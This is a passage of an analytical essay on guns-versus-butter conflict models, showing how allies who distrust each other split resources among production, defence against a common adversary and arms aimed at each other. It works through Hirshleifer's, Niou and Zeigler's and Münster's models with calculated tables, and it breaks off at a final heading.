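# Arming against allies while facing a common enemy: what guns-versus-butter models say

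## The choice between producing and arming

Guns-versus-butter models are economic models of conflict in which each party splits limited resources between making things to consume ("butter") and building the means to seize or defend what anyone has made ("guns"). Most of these models have two parties, who are simply enemies. With a third party, two groups can share an enemy and still distrust each other, a situation familiar from diplomatic history. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) starts from the observation that enemies often ally to confront a common threat, and adds that the partners may even be long-standing foes.

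Allies who are also rivals have a reason to keep some capacity to fight each other, and they must divert resources to it from production, from the common defence, or from both. The question of how much they divert, and from which, applies to medieval coalitions, to modern states and, in principle, to a humanity split into rival blocs and facing a single unified AI.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), a survey of the field, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the earliest version of these models, in 1954, and remarks that it had no discernible influence. In 1988, Jack Hirshleifer presented the version that economists now use. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) developed it further and showed that the parties need not fight openly, since one can dominate another while the two cooperate. These models all assume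 anarchy, meaning that no court or police force stands above the parties, so they can rely on a promise to disarm only as far as they can enforce it themselves.

### The basic model

Take two parties with equal resources, R each. Party 1 puts G₁ into arms and the remainder, R − G₁, into output. Party 2 does the same with G₂. All the output goes into one pool, and the arms determine who gets it. The formula that turns arms into outcomes is the contest success function, and the usual choice is the ratio form:

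p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

p₁ is party 1's chance of winning the whole pool. It can also be the share party 1 receives if the two sides look at each other's arsenals and divide the pool without fighting, which is called an armed settlement. The two readings are equivalent if the parties care only about the average result and fighting destroys nothing. In both cases, the parties have already spent resources on guns. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its fraction of all the arms.

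Party 1 therefore wants to maximise

V₁ = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) × (2R − G₁ − G₂)

and faces a trade-off each time it considers one more unit of arms. Its share of the pool rises, at the rate G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)². But the pool shrinks by one unit, and party 1 would have received a fraction G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) of that unit. It stops arming where the gain equals the loss:

G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² × (2R − G₁ − G₂) = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)

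Party 2 faces the same problem with the roles reversed. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only its own choice, and because the parties are identical, their choices are equal. If both choose G, the left side becomes (2R − 2G) / 4G, the right side becomes one half, and the equation reduces to R − G = G. Each party therefore puts half of what it has into arms. Because equal arms give neither an advantage, each ends up with R/2, half of what it would have had if both had stayed unarmed.

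More parties make it worse. Let n identical parties hold total resources of 1 and arm with g each. An extra unit of arms now raises a party's share at the rate (n − 1) / n²g, and the party bears only 1/n of the lost output. Equating gain and loss gives

(n − 1)(1 − ng) = ng, so that total arms ng = (n − 1) / n

Two parties spend half of their resources on arms, three spend two thirds and ten would spend nine tenths. The fraction rises with the number of parties, n, because each party has more of the others' output to capture and bears less of the damage its own arming does to the pool. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) gives the fraction spent on fighting for any decisiveness m, which in the same notation is m(n − 1) / [1 + m(n − 1)].

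These fractions are far too large to be forecasts of military budgets. Defence spending averaged 2.3 percent of GDP worldwide in 2022, and 4.6 percent in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*. Part of the gap probably comes from the basic model's assumption that all output can be captured. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, an attacker always keeps its own butter, and only the defender's is at stake. With equal resources and equal costs of arming, the defender then spends about 28 percent of its resources on arms, compared with 50 percent in the basic model. The basic model is more useful for comparisons, such as whether arming rises or falls when something changes, than for estimating levels of arming.

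### Decisiveness

Suppose one side has four guns for every five on the other side. With m at 0.5, the side with fewer guns has a 47 percent chance of winning, so the shortfall hardly matters. Its chance falls to 44 percent at m = 1, 39 percent at m = 2, and 25 percent at m = 5. As m grows without limit, the larger force's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

The parameter m can be thought of as the absence of luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation of the ratio formula in which each side's performance in battle is its arms multiplied by a random factor, and a higher m means that chance has less effect on who wins. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, judges, without measuring it, that m was higher for the large armies and artillery trains of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, writing in 2007, knew of no empirical estimates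 of these functions, so any result that depends on the exact value of m relies on an assumed value.

Parties arm more when decisiveness is higher, because each additional gun improves their odds more. Two equal parties spend a third of their resources on arms when the decisiveness parameter m is 0.5, half when it is 1 and two thirds when it is 2. Hirshleifer argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that anarchy can last only while decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above what the parties need to survive. Otherwise the contest tends to leave somebody in charge.

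Under the ratio form, a party with no arms loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle. This matters for allies because it means mutual disarmament can never be an equilibrium. If both sides were unarmed, the smallest purchase of weapons would raise the buyer's share from half to the whole. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, regarded this as a serious flaw, since peace and surrender do occur. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' arms, so that an unarmed party keeps something. In one of his examples, two sides compete for a fixed prize of 100, and if the outcome is not too sensitive to the difference, neither arms and each takes 50.

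Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited near-ideal fighting conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Most of the later literature uses the ratio form, largely because it is easier to work with. That formula builds in some arming between partners, regardless of how much they distrust each other.

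### Two blocs and an adversary

A simple example makes it possible to compare the models. Two allied blocs face a common enemy, the adversary. Each of the three acts as a single decision-maker and holds a third of all resources. Total resources are 1, and m is 1.

The problem lies between two reference cases. In one, the alliance is worthless and all three parties fight each other on equal terms. The three-player formula then gives total arms of 2/3, or 2/9 for each party.

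In the other, the united benchmark, the blocs trust each other completely and act as one player holding 2/3 of all resources against the adversary's 1/3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that two parties with unequal resources still choose equal arms, each spending m / (m + 1) of the average holding. Here the average is 1/2 and m = 1, so each side spends 1/4 on arms. That is 37.5 percent of the allies' resources and 75 percent of the adversary's.

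| | All three fight each other | Blocs act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Arms of the two blocs together | 0.444 | 0.250 |
| As a fraction of the blocs' resources | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Arms of the adversary | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Output of the two blocs together | 0.222 | 0.417 |
| Output of all three parties | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Blocs' combined chance of winning, or share | 66.7% | 50% |
| What the blocs expect to end up with | 0.222 | 0.250 |
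| What the adversary expects to end up with | 0.111 | 0.250 |

The right-hand column shows that the allies have only an even chance of winning, despite having twice the adversary's resources. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) explains this result, which Hirshleifer named the paradox of power, by the poorer side's stronger motive to fight. In the equations, both sides compete for the same pool, so the prize is equally large for each, and each gives up one unit of output for every unit of arms. The calculation is therefore the same regardless of who owned the resources to begin with. The allies put their additional resources into butter, which the adversary then has an even chance of taking.

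The even odds depend on this particular set-up and easily disappear when it changes. Skaperdas notes that larger resources bring more power once the parties dislike risk, or once their outputs complement each other so that neither is much use alone. High decisiveness has the same effect for a different reason. In the example, the adversary's arms rise with m until, at m = 2, it is putting all its resources into arms. Beyond that point the allies can arm more heavily than it can, and at m = 3 their chance of winning is about 58 percent. So the united benchmark of 1/4 against 1/4 is convenient for moderate decisiveness, but it probably understates what a united alliance with twice the resources could do.

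### Free-riding

Allies can fall short of the united benchmark even if they trust each other fully. A bloc that pays for defence protects its partner as well as itself but bears the whole expense, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the expense to the other. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded that free-riding leads alliances to devote too little to the common purpose and leaves their larger members with more than a proportional share of the burden. They presented data from NATO and the United Nations in support.

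The example can be adapted to show the size of the effect. Suppose the two blocs are perfectly peaceful towards each other. If the alliance wins, each bloc keeps its own output and they split the adversary's; if it loses, the adversary takes everything. Each bloc now chooses its own arms, giving up its own butter for a benefit that it shares equally with the other bloc. In the solution, the blocs' combined arms are about 0.17, compared with 0.25 in the united benchmark, which lowers the share of their resources spent on arms from 37.5 to 26 percent. The adversary's arms barely change, at 0.24, and the allies' chance of winning drops from 50 to 41 percent.

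The strength of free-riding depends heavily on who gives up butter to make a gun. If the blocs had pooled their output and agreed to split whatever remained, each would have shared the other's lost butter as well as the other's protection, and neither would have had an incentive to hold back. Hausken finds a similar contrast in larger groups, where members fight an outside group and also fight each other over the proceeds. When two groups of ten compete for a fixed external prize and each member uses its own resources, members spend 180 times as much fighting one another as they contribute to the fight with the other group. When they compete over their own pooled output, the two kinds of spending are nearly equal, at 18 to 19.

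Rivalry can also reduce free-riding. Niou and Zeigler find that allies who distrust each other commit more resources to conflict and rely less on their partners' contributions. This is possible when weapons are useful against both the enemy and the ally.

### What rivalry can cost

"Absorbed by rivalry" can mean at least three quantities, which can move in opposite directions. The first is spending on internal arms, which are arms aimed at allies. The rivalry share is this spending as a fraction of the allies' combined resources. The second is lost output, compared with what the allies would have produced had they acted as one. The third is lost strength against the adversary, seen in fewer external arms (those aimed at the adversary) or in worse odds.

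Suppose each side starts from the united benchmark, and the two blocs then aim 0.05 of arms at each other, using weapons that are useless against the adversary. If the blocs take the 0.05 out of their external arms, they face the adversary's 0.25 with only 0.20, and their chance of winning falls from 50 to 44 percent while their output stays the same. If they take it out of production, the odds stay even and their output falls by 12 percent. The rivalry share is 7.5 percent of their resources in both cases. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how the blocs and the adversary adjust, and this arithmetic holds the adversary's choices fixed. Models with separate arms, such as Hausken's and the one in Münster's *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, include those adjustments.

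When arms are dual-use, counting against both the adversary and the ally, the rivalry share is not well defined, because no particular gun can be assigned to the rivalry between allies. The three-way contest in the table is the extreme case. Compared with the united benchmark, the blocs' output falls by almost half, but their combined chance of beating the adversary rises from one half to two thirds, because the arms they acquired out of fear of each other also count against the adversary. Whether this leaves the allies worse off depends on what they stand to lose. If they only want butter, it is a modest loss, 0.222 against 0.250. For parties whose survival depends on the adversary not winning, and who could count on either bloc to spare the other if it won, the same outcome is an improvement.

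By contrast, the peaceful alliance that free-rides has no internal arms and produces more than the united benchmark (0.495 against 0.417), but its odds against the adversary are worse. A weak common defence is therefore poor evidence of rivalry by itself. Attributing the shortfall to distrust would require comparing the allies with partners who trust each other but still decide separately how much to contribute.

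## Arms that work against both the enemy and the ally

Distrust between allies need not weaken the common defence, because most weapons they acquire to guard against each other can also be used against the enemy. But this also means that an ally's strength can be a danger as well as a help. In 1980, Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf monarchies began to finance Saddam Hussein's war against Iran, whose revolution they feared. Iraq also had claims on Gulf Arab territory, and ten years later its army invaded Kuwait.

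Niou and Zeigler use that episode to introduce a model in which all arms can be used against both the enemy and the ally. Their main result, which they call the alliance paradox, is that an alliance that might fall apart is more likely to beat its enemy than one that is certain to hold. They also find that some risk of collapse can leave the allies better off. The first result holds up reasonably well when the assumptions change, but the second is very fragile.

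### An alliance that may collapse

Two allies, 1 and 2, face an adversary, 3. They start with resources R₁, R₂ and R₃, which add up to 1, and acquire arms G₁, G₂ and G₃. A is the allies' combined arms, G₁ + G₂, and T is the total arms of all three parties. Decisiveness is 1.

The three choose their arms at the same time, knowing that the alliance will collapse with probability v. If it holds, the allies beat the adversary with probability A/T. Each then keeps its own output and takes a part of the adversary's, in proportion to the arms it contributed. If they lose, the adversary takes everything. If the alliance collapses, each party fights the other two, and one of them wins the output of all three. Ally 1 therefore expects

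U₁ = (1 − v) × (A / T) × [R₁ − G₁ + (G₁ / A)(R₃ − G₃)] + v × (G₁ / T) × (1 − T)

The partner's arms, G₂, appear in both halves of this expression. In the first half, they add to A and improve the odds against the adversary. In the second, they are among the arms pointed at ally 1 and lower its chance of winning.

In several earlier models, allies who win are certain to fight each other afterwards. Niou and Zeigler object that allies often stay at peace, and that those who do fall out may do so before they have won. In their model, a falling-out is possible but not certain, and it can happen before the adversary is defeated.

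How heavily an ally arms depends on how much its arms will decide. If the alliance holds and wins, arms determine only who gets the adversary's resources. If it collapses, they determine who gets everybody's. The fraction of all resources that an ally can expect arms to distribute is

K = (1 − v) × R₃ + v

The adversary expects (G₃ / T) × (1 − T), which is the same as G₃/T − G₃. One more unit of arms raises the first part by A/T² and costs one unit, so the adversary stops arming where A = T². At that point the alliance's odds, A/T, are equal to T. Each ally likewise stops where one more unit brings it no net gain, and adding the two allies' conditions together gives A/T + 2T = 1 + K. Putting the two results together,

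A / T = T = (1 + K) / 3

which leads to the formulas that Niou and Zeigler give for the arms of each side:

A = (1 + K)² / 9 and G₃ = (1 + K)(2 − K) / 9

A higher chance of collapse raises K, and a higher K raises both the allies' arms and their odds of winning. These two effects are enough to prove the alliance paradox, as long as no party runs out of resources.

### Three equal parties

Suppose each party holds a third of all resources, as in the earlier example. Niou and Zeigler plot the allies' arms and payoffs for this case but don't list the values, so the figures below are calculated from their formulas.

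| Chance that the alliance collapses (v) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies' arms, as a fraction of their resources | 29.6% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Adversary's arms, as a fraction of its resources | 74.1% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| Alliance's odds (chance that the adversary loses) | 44.4% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Chance that a given ally is on the winning side | 44.4% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
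| What each ally expects to end up with | 0.1235 | 0.1250 | 0.1235 | 0.1111 |
| What the adversary expects to end up with | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.198 | 0.111 |

An even chance of collapse adds 16.7 percentage points to the fraction of their resources that the allies spend on arms. This increase is the model's closest equivalent to a rivalry share. It slightly understates the effect of rivalry, because even at v = 0 the allies compete over the spoils, and each knows that more arms will bring it a larger part of the adversary's output. They therefore spend 29.6 percent at v = 0, compared with 26 percent in the fully peaceful alliance that splits the spoils evenly.

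The adversary's arming barely changes. When the three states have equal resources, the share it puts into arms rises from 74 to 75 percent and then falls again. Niou and Zeigler attribute its losses partly to having to arm more against a more heavily armed alliance, but it loses mainly because it wins less often and has less output to take when it does win. In their model, an adversary is always better off facing allies who trust each other.

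Even a very shaky alliance is worth more to its members than no alliance. Without one, each party expects 0.111, and any v below 1 gives each ally more than that. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), a survey of formal models, describes a "paradox of alliance formation" in which, in many three-party contests, two parties gain nothing by uniting against the third because they must share the prize and each makes less effort. Here the alliance benefits its members because allies who may keep their own butter arm less than three open enemies do. Total arms are 0.44 of all resources at v = 0 and 0.67 at v = 1.

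### Fear offsets free-riding

At v = 1/4, the allies spend 37.5 percent of their resources on arms and have even odds, exactly as they would in the united benchmark, because two mistakes cancel out.

When its partner adds a small unit of arms, ally 1 gains about a sixth of a unit of output if the alliance holds, because the improvement in the odds outweighs the larger cut of the spoils that the partner will claim. If the alliance collapses, ally 1 loses half a unit. When the chance of collapse, v, is 1/4, the expected gain and the expected loss are each an eighth of a unit, so they cancel. The partner considers neither when it decides how much to arm. Ignoring the gain makes it arm too little, which is free-riding, while ignoring the loss makes it arm too much. Ally 1 would like its partner to arm more when the chance of collapse is below 1/4 and less when it is above.

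The figure of 1/4 is specific to an adversary with a third of all resources. The general condition is K = 1/2, or

v = (1/2 − R₃) / (1 − R₃)

If the adversary holds a quarter of all resources, a one-in-three chance of collapse brings the allies up to the united benchmark. If it holds 40 percent, a one-in-six chance is enough. Once it holds half, the scramble for its output alone offsets free-riding, and any fear of collapse makes the allies arm too much. By Niou and Zeigler's own formulas, no degree of rivalry raises the payoff of equal allies facing an adversary with half or more of all resources. This contradicts their general proposition that some degree of rivalry always raises an ally's payoff.

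The gain, where it exists, is tiny. Raising v from 0 to 1/4 increases each ally's expected payoff from 0.1235 to 0.1250, or about 1 percent. The alliance's odds of winning rise from 44 to 50 percent, but the total output of all three parties falls from 0.56 to 0.50, so the allies win a smaller prize more often. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, a party prefers a partner with a 30 percent chance of falling out with it to one with a 10 percent chance, though the expected payoffs are nearly equal, at 0.1249 and 0.1244 respectively. They use the same payoff formula to explain when a weak party should join the stronger side or oppose it. They acknowledge in a footnote that small changes in v or in the adversary's resources easily reverse the ranking.

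The gain is small because free-riding does little harm, at least to parties who only want butter. In the equal-thirds example, free-riding lowers the allies' payoff by 1 percent relative to the united benchmark, while the adversary gains 23 percent. *External Threat and Collective Action* (Niou and Tan 2005) had already shown that free-riding can benefit everyone when the outside threat responds to what the allies do.

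For allies who care most about stopping the adversary, raising v from 0 to 1/2 increases their chance of doing so by 11 percentage points and leaves their expected payoff unchanged. They give up some butter, but they are more likely to keep the rest.

Pooling their output would also bring allies to the united benchmark, without relying on fear or risking collapse. A sharing rule can have some of the same effect. Bloch reports that groups that divide a prize according to effort get more effort from their members, although when two equal groups both adopt the rule, both end up worse off than if they had divided their prizes equally. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended that each ally pay a fixed percentage of any addition to the common forces, as NATO members already did for shared pipelines and supply depots. Fear's one practical advantage over these arrangements is that it does not require promises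 the allies can rely on.

### Which ally carries the burden

Olson and Zeckhauser used two imaginary countries to explain why small allies tend to rely on large ones. Big Atlantis is twice the size of Little Atlantis but otherwise identical. Suppose it also provides twice as much defence, so that each carries a proportional burden. Both get the same total protection, and one more unit of defence would cost either country the same, but it would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, which has twice as much to protect. Either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, and the burden shifts towards the larger country.

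They checked this against NATO's defence budgets for 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across 14 members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share, but only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal, one of the smallest members, spent 7.7 percent because it was using its forces to fight an independence movement in Angola, a purpose its allies did not share.

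Niou and Zeigler find that rivalry between allies can reverse the pattern. In their example, the stronger ally holds 46 percent of all resources, the weaker ally 29 percent and the adversary 25 percent. With no risk of collapse, their formulas give an extreme version of what happens in Atlantis: the stronger ally spends 36.8 percent of its own resources on arms and the weaker one 1.4 percent. At v = 1/2, they calculate that the stronger ally spends 35 percent and the weaker one 44.7 percent.

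The reversal follows from the paradox of power. In a three-way fight where everything is at stake, each party acquires arms equal to 2/9 of the three parties' combined resources, whatever it started with. That amounts to 48 percent of the stronger ally's resources and 77 percent of the weaker ally's. The more likely the three-way fight, the closer the two allies come to having equal arsenals, which take a larger share of the weaker ally's resources. Until v reaches about 0.57, the stronger ally has fewer arms than it would with no risk of collapse, and the weaker ally more than makes up the difference. Niou and Zeigler call this reverse free-riding.

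The two allies carry equal burdens at v = 1/3, where each devotes a third of its resources to arms. The alliance also matches the united benchmark at this point. These two results coincide for any division of resources between the allies, provided nobody hits its resource limit, because the level of fear that exactly offsets free-riding also makes each ally's arms proportional to its resources. The larger ally carries more than its share when there is less fear, and the smaller one does when there is more.

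Equal burdens hurt the weaker ally, which had benefited greatly from free-riding. Its expected payoff falls from 0.119 at v = 0 to 0.097 at v = 1/3, while the stronger ally's rises from 0.124 to 0.153. Their combined payoff rises by about 3 percent. The weaker ally is worse off at every positive value of v than at v = 0, although Niou and Zeigler write that less well-endowed allies also stand to gain from some rivalry. Even a small inequality between the allies can produce this result. If the adversary holds a third of all resources, one ally holds 31 percent, and its partner holds the rest, the ally with 31 percent loses from any degree of rivalry.

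The older theory already contained much of this. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote in 1966 that suspicious allies may enlarge their forces "because of conceivable future conflicts with each other", and that this makes the common defence less inadequate and the burden less lopsided. They advised the United States not to hope for too much unity among its partners, since the smaller members of NATO might then spend even less. The newer model adds that the burden can become lopsided in the opposite direction, and estimates how much fear that would take.

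The older paper also gives a reason to doubt that fear is always useful. In an all-out war, or under extreme insecurity, countries may not cut their own defence when an ally adds to it. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American mobilisation kept adding strength to its side. If free-riding disappears when survival is at stake, rivalry is not needed to correct it. Rivalry would still improve the allies' odds, but it would push their arms above the united benchmark.

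Niou and Zeigler suggest the Baltic states as a present-day case, which increased their defence budgets as doubts grew about whether the United States and NATO would defend them against Russia. The case fits the model only partly. Baltic governments worry that their allies will not defend them, a risk that Bloch and others call abandonment, but they do not expect those allies to attack. In the model, the alliance's collapse both removes the partner's protection and adds its guns to the threat. The second effect makes an ally's arms dangerous, and the Baltic case does not illustrate it.

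### Where the assumptions matter

The model takes the chance of collapse, v, as given, so nothing the allies do changes it. This assumption is fairly harmless for equal allies. Once all three parties have armed, the adversary's chance of winning is G₃/T whether or not the alliance holds, so a collapse does not change the allies' combined expected payoff. It can only redistribute that payoff between them, and with equal arms and resources there is nothing to redistribute. Neither ally therefore has a stake in whether the alliance survives, or a reason to adjust its arms to make a collapse more or less likely. However, v still affects how much the allies arm. They cannot simply settle at the convenient value of 1/4, because arms that make collapse more likely also give them reason to arm more.

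With unequal allies the assumption is much harder to defend. A collapse benefits whichever ally has a larger share of the alliance's arms than of its resources. In the example with 0.46 and 0.29, at v = 0, the stronger ally has nearly all the arms and could expect 0.237 from a collapse, compared with 0.124 if the alliance holds. At v = 1/2 the weaker ally is the one that would gain, getting 0.110 from a collapse and 0.087 if the alliance holds. The only value at which neither wants to break away is v = 1/3, where arms are proportional to resources. If the allies themselves decide whether the alliance lasts, unequal allies would not stay together at most values of v, including v = 1/2, where the burdens are reversed.

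*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) provides similar evidence from an experiment. Two players fought a third for a prize and, if they won, chose between sharing it and fighting each other for the whole. The more unequal their contributions to the joint fight, the more likely they were to fight each other, and the harder they fought. In this experiment, the risk of conflict between allies depended on their own earlier choices and was not fixed in advance.

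In the model, a collapse also destroys nothing, and the gain of about 1 percent at v = 1/4 depends on this. If falling out reduced what each ally could expect after a collapse by just 5 percent, with arms unchanged, the gain would disappear, although the better odds would remain.

Those odds depend partly on assuming a decisiveness of 1, which means that two separate forces do as well against the adversary as one combined force of the same total size. At higher decisiveness, a divided side is weaker. In the equal-thirds example at v = 1/4, each ally has half as many arms as the adversary. With those arms and a decisiveness of 2, the adversary's chance of winning is still one half while the alliance holds, but rises to two thirds if the allies split and all three fight. At a decisiveness below 1, the effect reverses, and the adversary would rather face one army than two. So when decisiveness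 is above 1, the alliance's collapse directly helps the adversary, and rivalry improves the allies' position only if the additional arms outweigh that effect.

The model's results depend most on the assumption of perfect dual use. Going from v = 0 to v = 1/4, the allies add arms worth about 0.05 of all resources. If everyone's spending stays at the levels the model predicts, roughly nine tenths of these additional arms must work against the adversary for the allies to end up with at least as much as they had at v = 0. Their odds of winning improve even if most of the additional arms don't work against the adversary. But the allies' spending would probably not stay the same. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, effort in the first fight did not carry over to the second, and players who expected a fight with their ally put less effort into beating the common enemy. This is the opposite of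 the alliance paradox, and it suggests that the paradox depends on arms outlasting the first contest or serving in both, rather than on distrust itself.

Distrust can also make a given quantity of arms less useful. Olson and Zeckhauser expected suspicious allies to coordinate less well, making their larger forces less efficient, but Niou and Zeigler leave this out. If the adversary's arms stay the same, we can calculate how much inefficiency would cancel the paradox. At v = 1/4, the alliance's odds drop back to 44 percent if poor coordination wastes a fifth of the allies' strength. At v = 1/2, the loss has to be 36 percent. These losses are large, but perhaps not implausible for armies that will not share plans or intelligence.

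The "alliance's odds" are the probability that the adversary loses, including cases where the allies turn on each other and one of them defeats both its former partner and the adversary. For equal thirds, the chance that any given ally ends up on the winning side is (4 − v²)/9. This falls steadily as v rises, from 44 percent with no risk of collapse to 33 percent when collapse is certain, while the alliance's odds climb from 44 to 67 percent. Which figure matters depends on whether an ally could live under its partner's rule; if it could not, rivalry makes it less safe.

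Even the more favourable figure assumes that, after the alliance collapses in Niou and Zeigler's model, neither ally joins the adversary against the other. They describe this three-way fight as the most pessimistic case, but an ally whose partner defects to the enemy is surely worse off. The partner's arms would then count on the adversary's side, and the combined odds of the former allies would no longer measure anything useful.

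Civil wars offer some evidence on the paradox. Zeigler (2013), in *In the Shadow of Rivalry*, tested an earlier version of the theory on alliances between rebel groups from 1944 to 2001. Alliances marked by rivalry were more likely to end in rebel victory, as the model predicts, and war was also more likely to break out again afterwards, however the first one had ended. But the link with victory could be due to selection, because rebel groups choose their partners, and groups that dislike each other may join forces mainly when they expect to win together. That would produce the same correlation even if fear of a partner had no effect on how hard anyone fought.

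## Arms that work only against the ally

Some of what allies spend on guarding against each other is useless against anyone else. A fort on their shared border, or a spy in the partner's war ministry, adds nothing to the common front. Niou and Zeigler's alliance paradox depends on such spending being small. Münster makes the opposite assumption. Each player divides one stock of effort among production, a contest between groups, and a contest within its own group, and arms for one contest do nothing in the other. Internal arms therefore have a definite size, and the rivalry share can be calculated.

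In the example where two blocs and an adversary each hold a third of all resources, each bloc puts half of its resources into arms against the other. The blocs' odds against the adversary still stay even, but this result is much more fragile than the first.

### One budget, three uses

In Münster's main model, n identical players are divided into J groups of equal size. All output goes into a common pool. External arms determine how much of the pool each group gets, and internal arms determine how the members divide it. Everyone chooses at the same time, so nobody can wait for the outside contest to finish before arming against a partner. The model has five parameters:

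- a is the decisiveness of the contest within each group.
- b is the decisiveness of the contest between groups.
- γ (gamma) is the part of a group's takings that internal arms divide. The members split the remainder equally, whatever their arms.
- δ (delta) is the corresponding part of the whole pool that external arms divide between the groups.
- h measures returns to scale. If h is 1, doubling the effort put into production doubles output, and if h is higher, output more than doubles.

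In equilibrium, the average player divides its effort in proportion to three numbers:

internal arms : external arms : production = aγ(n − J) : bδ(J − 1) : h

The share of each is its own number divided by the sum of the three:

internal share = aγ(n − J) / [aγ(n − J) + bδ(J − 1) + h]

external share = bδ(J − 1) / [aγ(n − J) + bδ(J − 1) + h]

production share = h / [aγ(n − J) + bδ(J − 1) + h]

With two alliances of two players each and all five parameters equal to 1, half of all effort goes to internal arms and a quarter to each of the other two uses.

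Raising b to 2 changes the proportions to 2 : 2 : 1. Internal arms drop from 50 to 40 percent, which is Münster's version of the group cohesion effect. Production also drops, from 25 to 20 percent, because a sharper outside contest draws effort from both other uses, so less infighting does not mean more production. Halving a instead gives 1 : 1 : 1. Internal arms fall to a third, and the freed effort goes to both production and the outside contest. Münster calls this the reversed group cohesion effect. Because a and γ appear only as a product, an agreement to split half of the takings equally would have the same effect as halving a.

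Internal arms also grow with the number of partners each player has. Twelve players in two groups of six put 83 percent of their effort into internal arms and 8 percent into external arms. In six groups of two, they put in 50 and 42 percent. Production stays at 8 percent because the two contests are equally sharp (aγ = bδ), so regrouping the players only moves effort from one contest to the other.

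The model determines each player's internal arms, but only a group's total external arms and total production, so it cannot show how much each ally contributes to the common defence. When output is pooled, every member loses the same amount from a forgone unit of butter, whoever gave it up. Pooling also removes the incentive to free-ride.

### Several blocs against one adversary

Münster also solves the case of two groups that differ in size but whose members all have equal resources. This covers an alliance of two blocs facing one adversary with the same resources as each bloc. It does not cover an alliance whose fixed total resources are split among more blocs, so the derivation below, which is not in the paper, extends Münster's first-order conditions to that case.

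Total resources are 1. The allies hold a share W, divided equally among k blocs, and the adversary holds the rest. The allies' combined internal arms are I, their combined external arms are E, and the adversary's arms are F, so the total output of all parties is Q = 1 − I − E − F. To keep the formulas short, γ, δ and h are all 1.

A bloc receives p × r × Q, where p is the alliance's share of the pool (or its chance of winning it) and r is the bloc's share of what the alliance gets. One more unit of arms of either kind reduces Q by one unit, a proportional loss of 1/Q. A bloc therefore buys each kind of arms until the proportional gain in r or p is also 1/Q. If x is one bloc's internal arms, the condition for r is

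a(1 − r) / x = 1 / Q

With k equal blocs, r is 1/k. Solving for x and adding up over the blocs gives I = a(k − 1)Q. The conditions for external arms are

b(1 − p) / E = 1 / Q for each bloc, and bp / F = 1 / Q for the adversary

Together, they require E/F = (1 − p)/p, which means that the side with more external arms must have the worse odds. Under the contest success function, the side with more arms has the better odds. Both can be true only if E and F are equal, so p is one half and each side's external arms are bQ/2. Substituting all this into the definition of Q gives

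Q = 1 / [1 + b + a(k − 1)]

rivalry share = I / W = a(k − 1) / (W × [1 + b + a(k − 1)])

These are the results with W at 2/3 and b at 1:

| | One united bloc | Two blocs, a = 0.1 | Two blocs, a = 1 | Three blocs, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal arms, as a fraction of the allies' resources | 0% | 7.1% | 50% | 75% |
| External arms, as a fraction of the allies' resources | 37.5% | 35.7% | 25% | 18.75% |
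| Production, as a fraction of the allies' resources | 62.5% | 57.1% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Adversary's arms, as a fraction of its resources | 75% | 71.4% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Output of all parties | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Allies' odds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| What the allies together expect to end up with | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

The allies' losses from rivalry depend heavily on how decisive the internal contest is. If an ally gains little by being better armed than the other, as when a is 0.1, rivalry uses about 7 percent of their resources and lowers their expected payoff by 5 percent. If internal arms work as well as external ones, rivalry uses half of their resources and lowers their expected payoff by a third.

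Internal arms take so many resources partly because each bloc's butter goes into a common pool, and the bloc gets back only what its internal arms can secure against its partner. A bloc also bears only part of the output lost when it buys another internal weapon. With two allied blocs and even odds, it bears a quarter of the loss, its partner another quarter and the adversary the remaining half.

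The three-bloc column describes an alliance that splits further without gaining resources. If a third bloc as large as the others joined instead, the allies would hold three quarters of all resources and spend two thirds of that on internal arms. The amount of internal arms in the formula does not depend on W, so the same rivalry takes a larger share of a poorer alliance's resources. For two blocs with a at 1, the rivalry share is 42 percent when the allies hold four fifths of all resources and 67 percent when they hold half.

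If those two blocs held half of all resources, they would have nothing left for production, and if they held any less, their spending under the formula would exceed what they own. Both sides produce something in every column of the table, though the three blocs come close to that limit. With four blocs splitting two thirds of all resources, the formula goes over the limit and the allies stop producing altogether. When the model is solved again with spending capped at what they own, they put about 85 percent of their resources into internal arms, and their odds finally fall, to 48 percent.

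### Why the odds stay even

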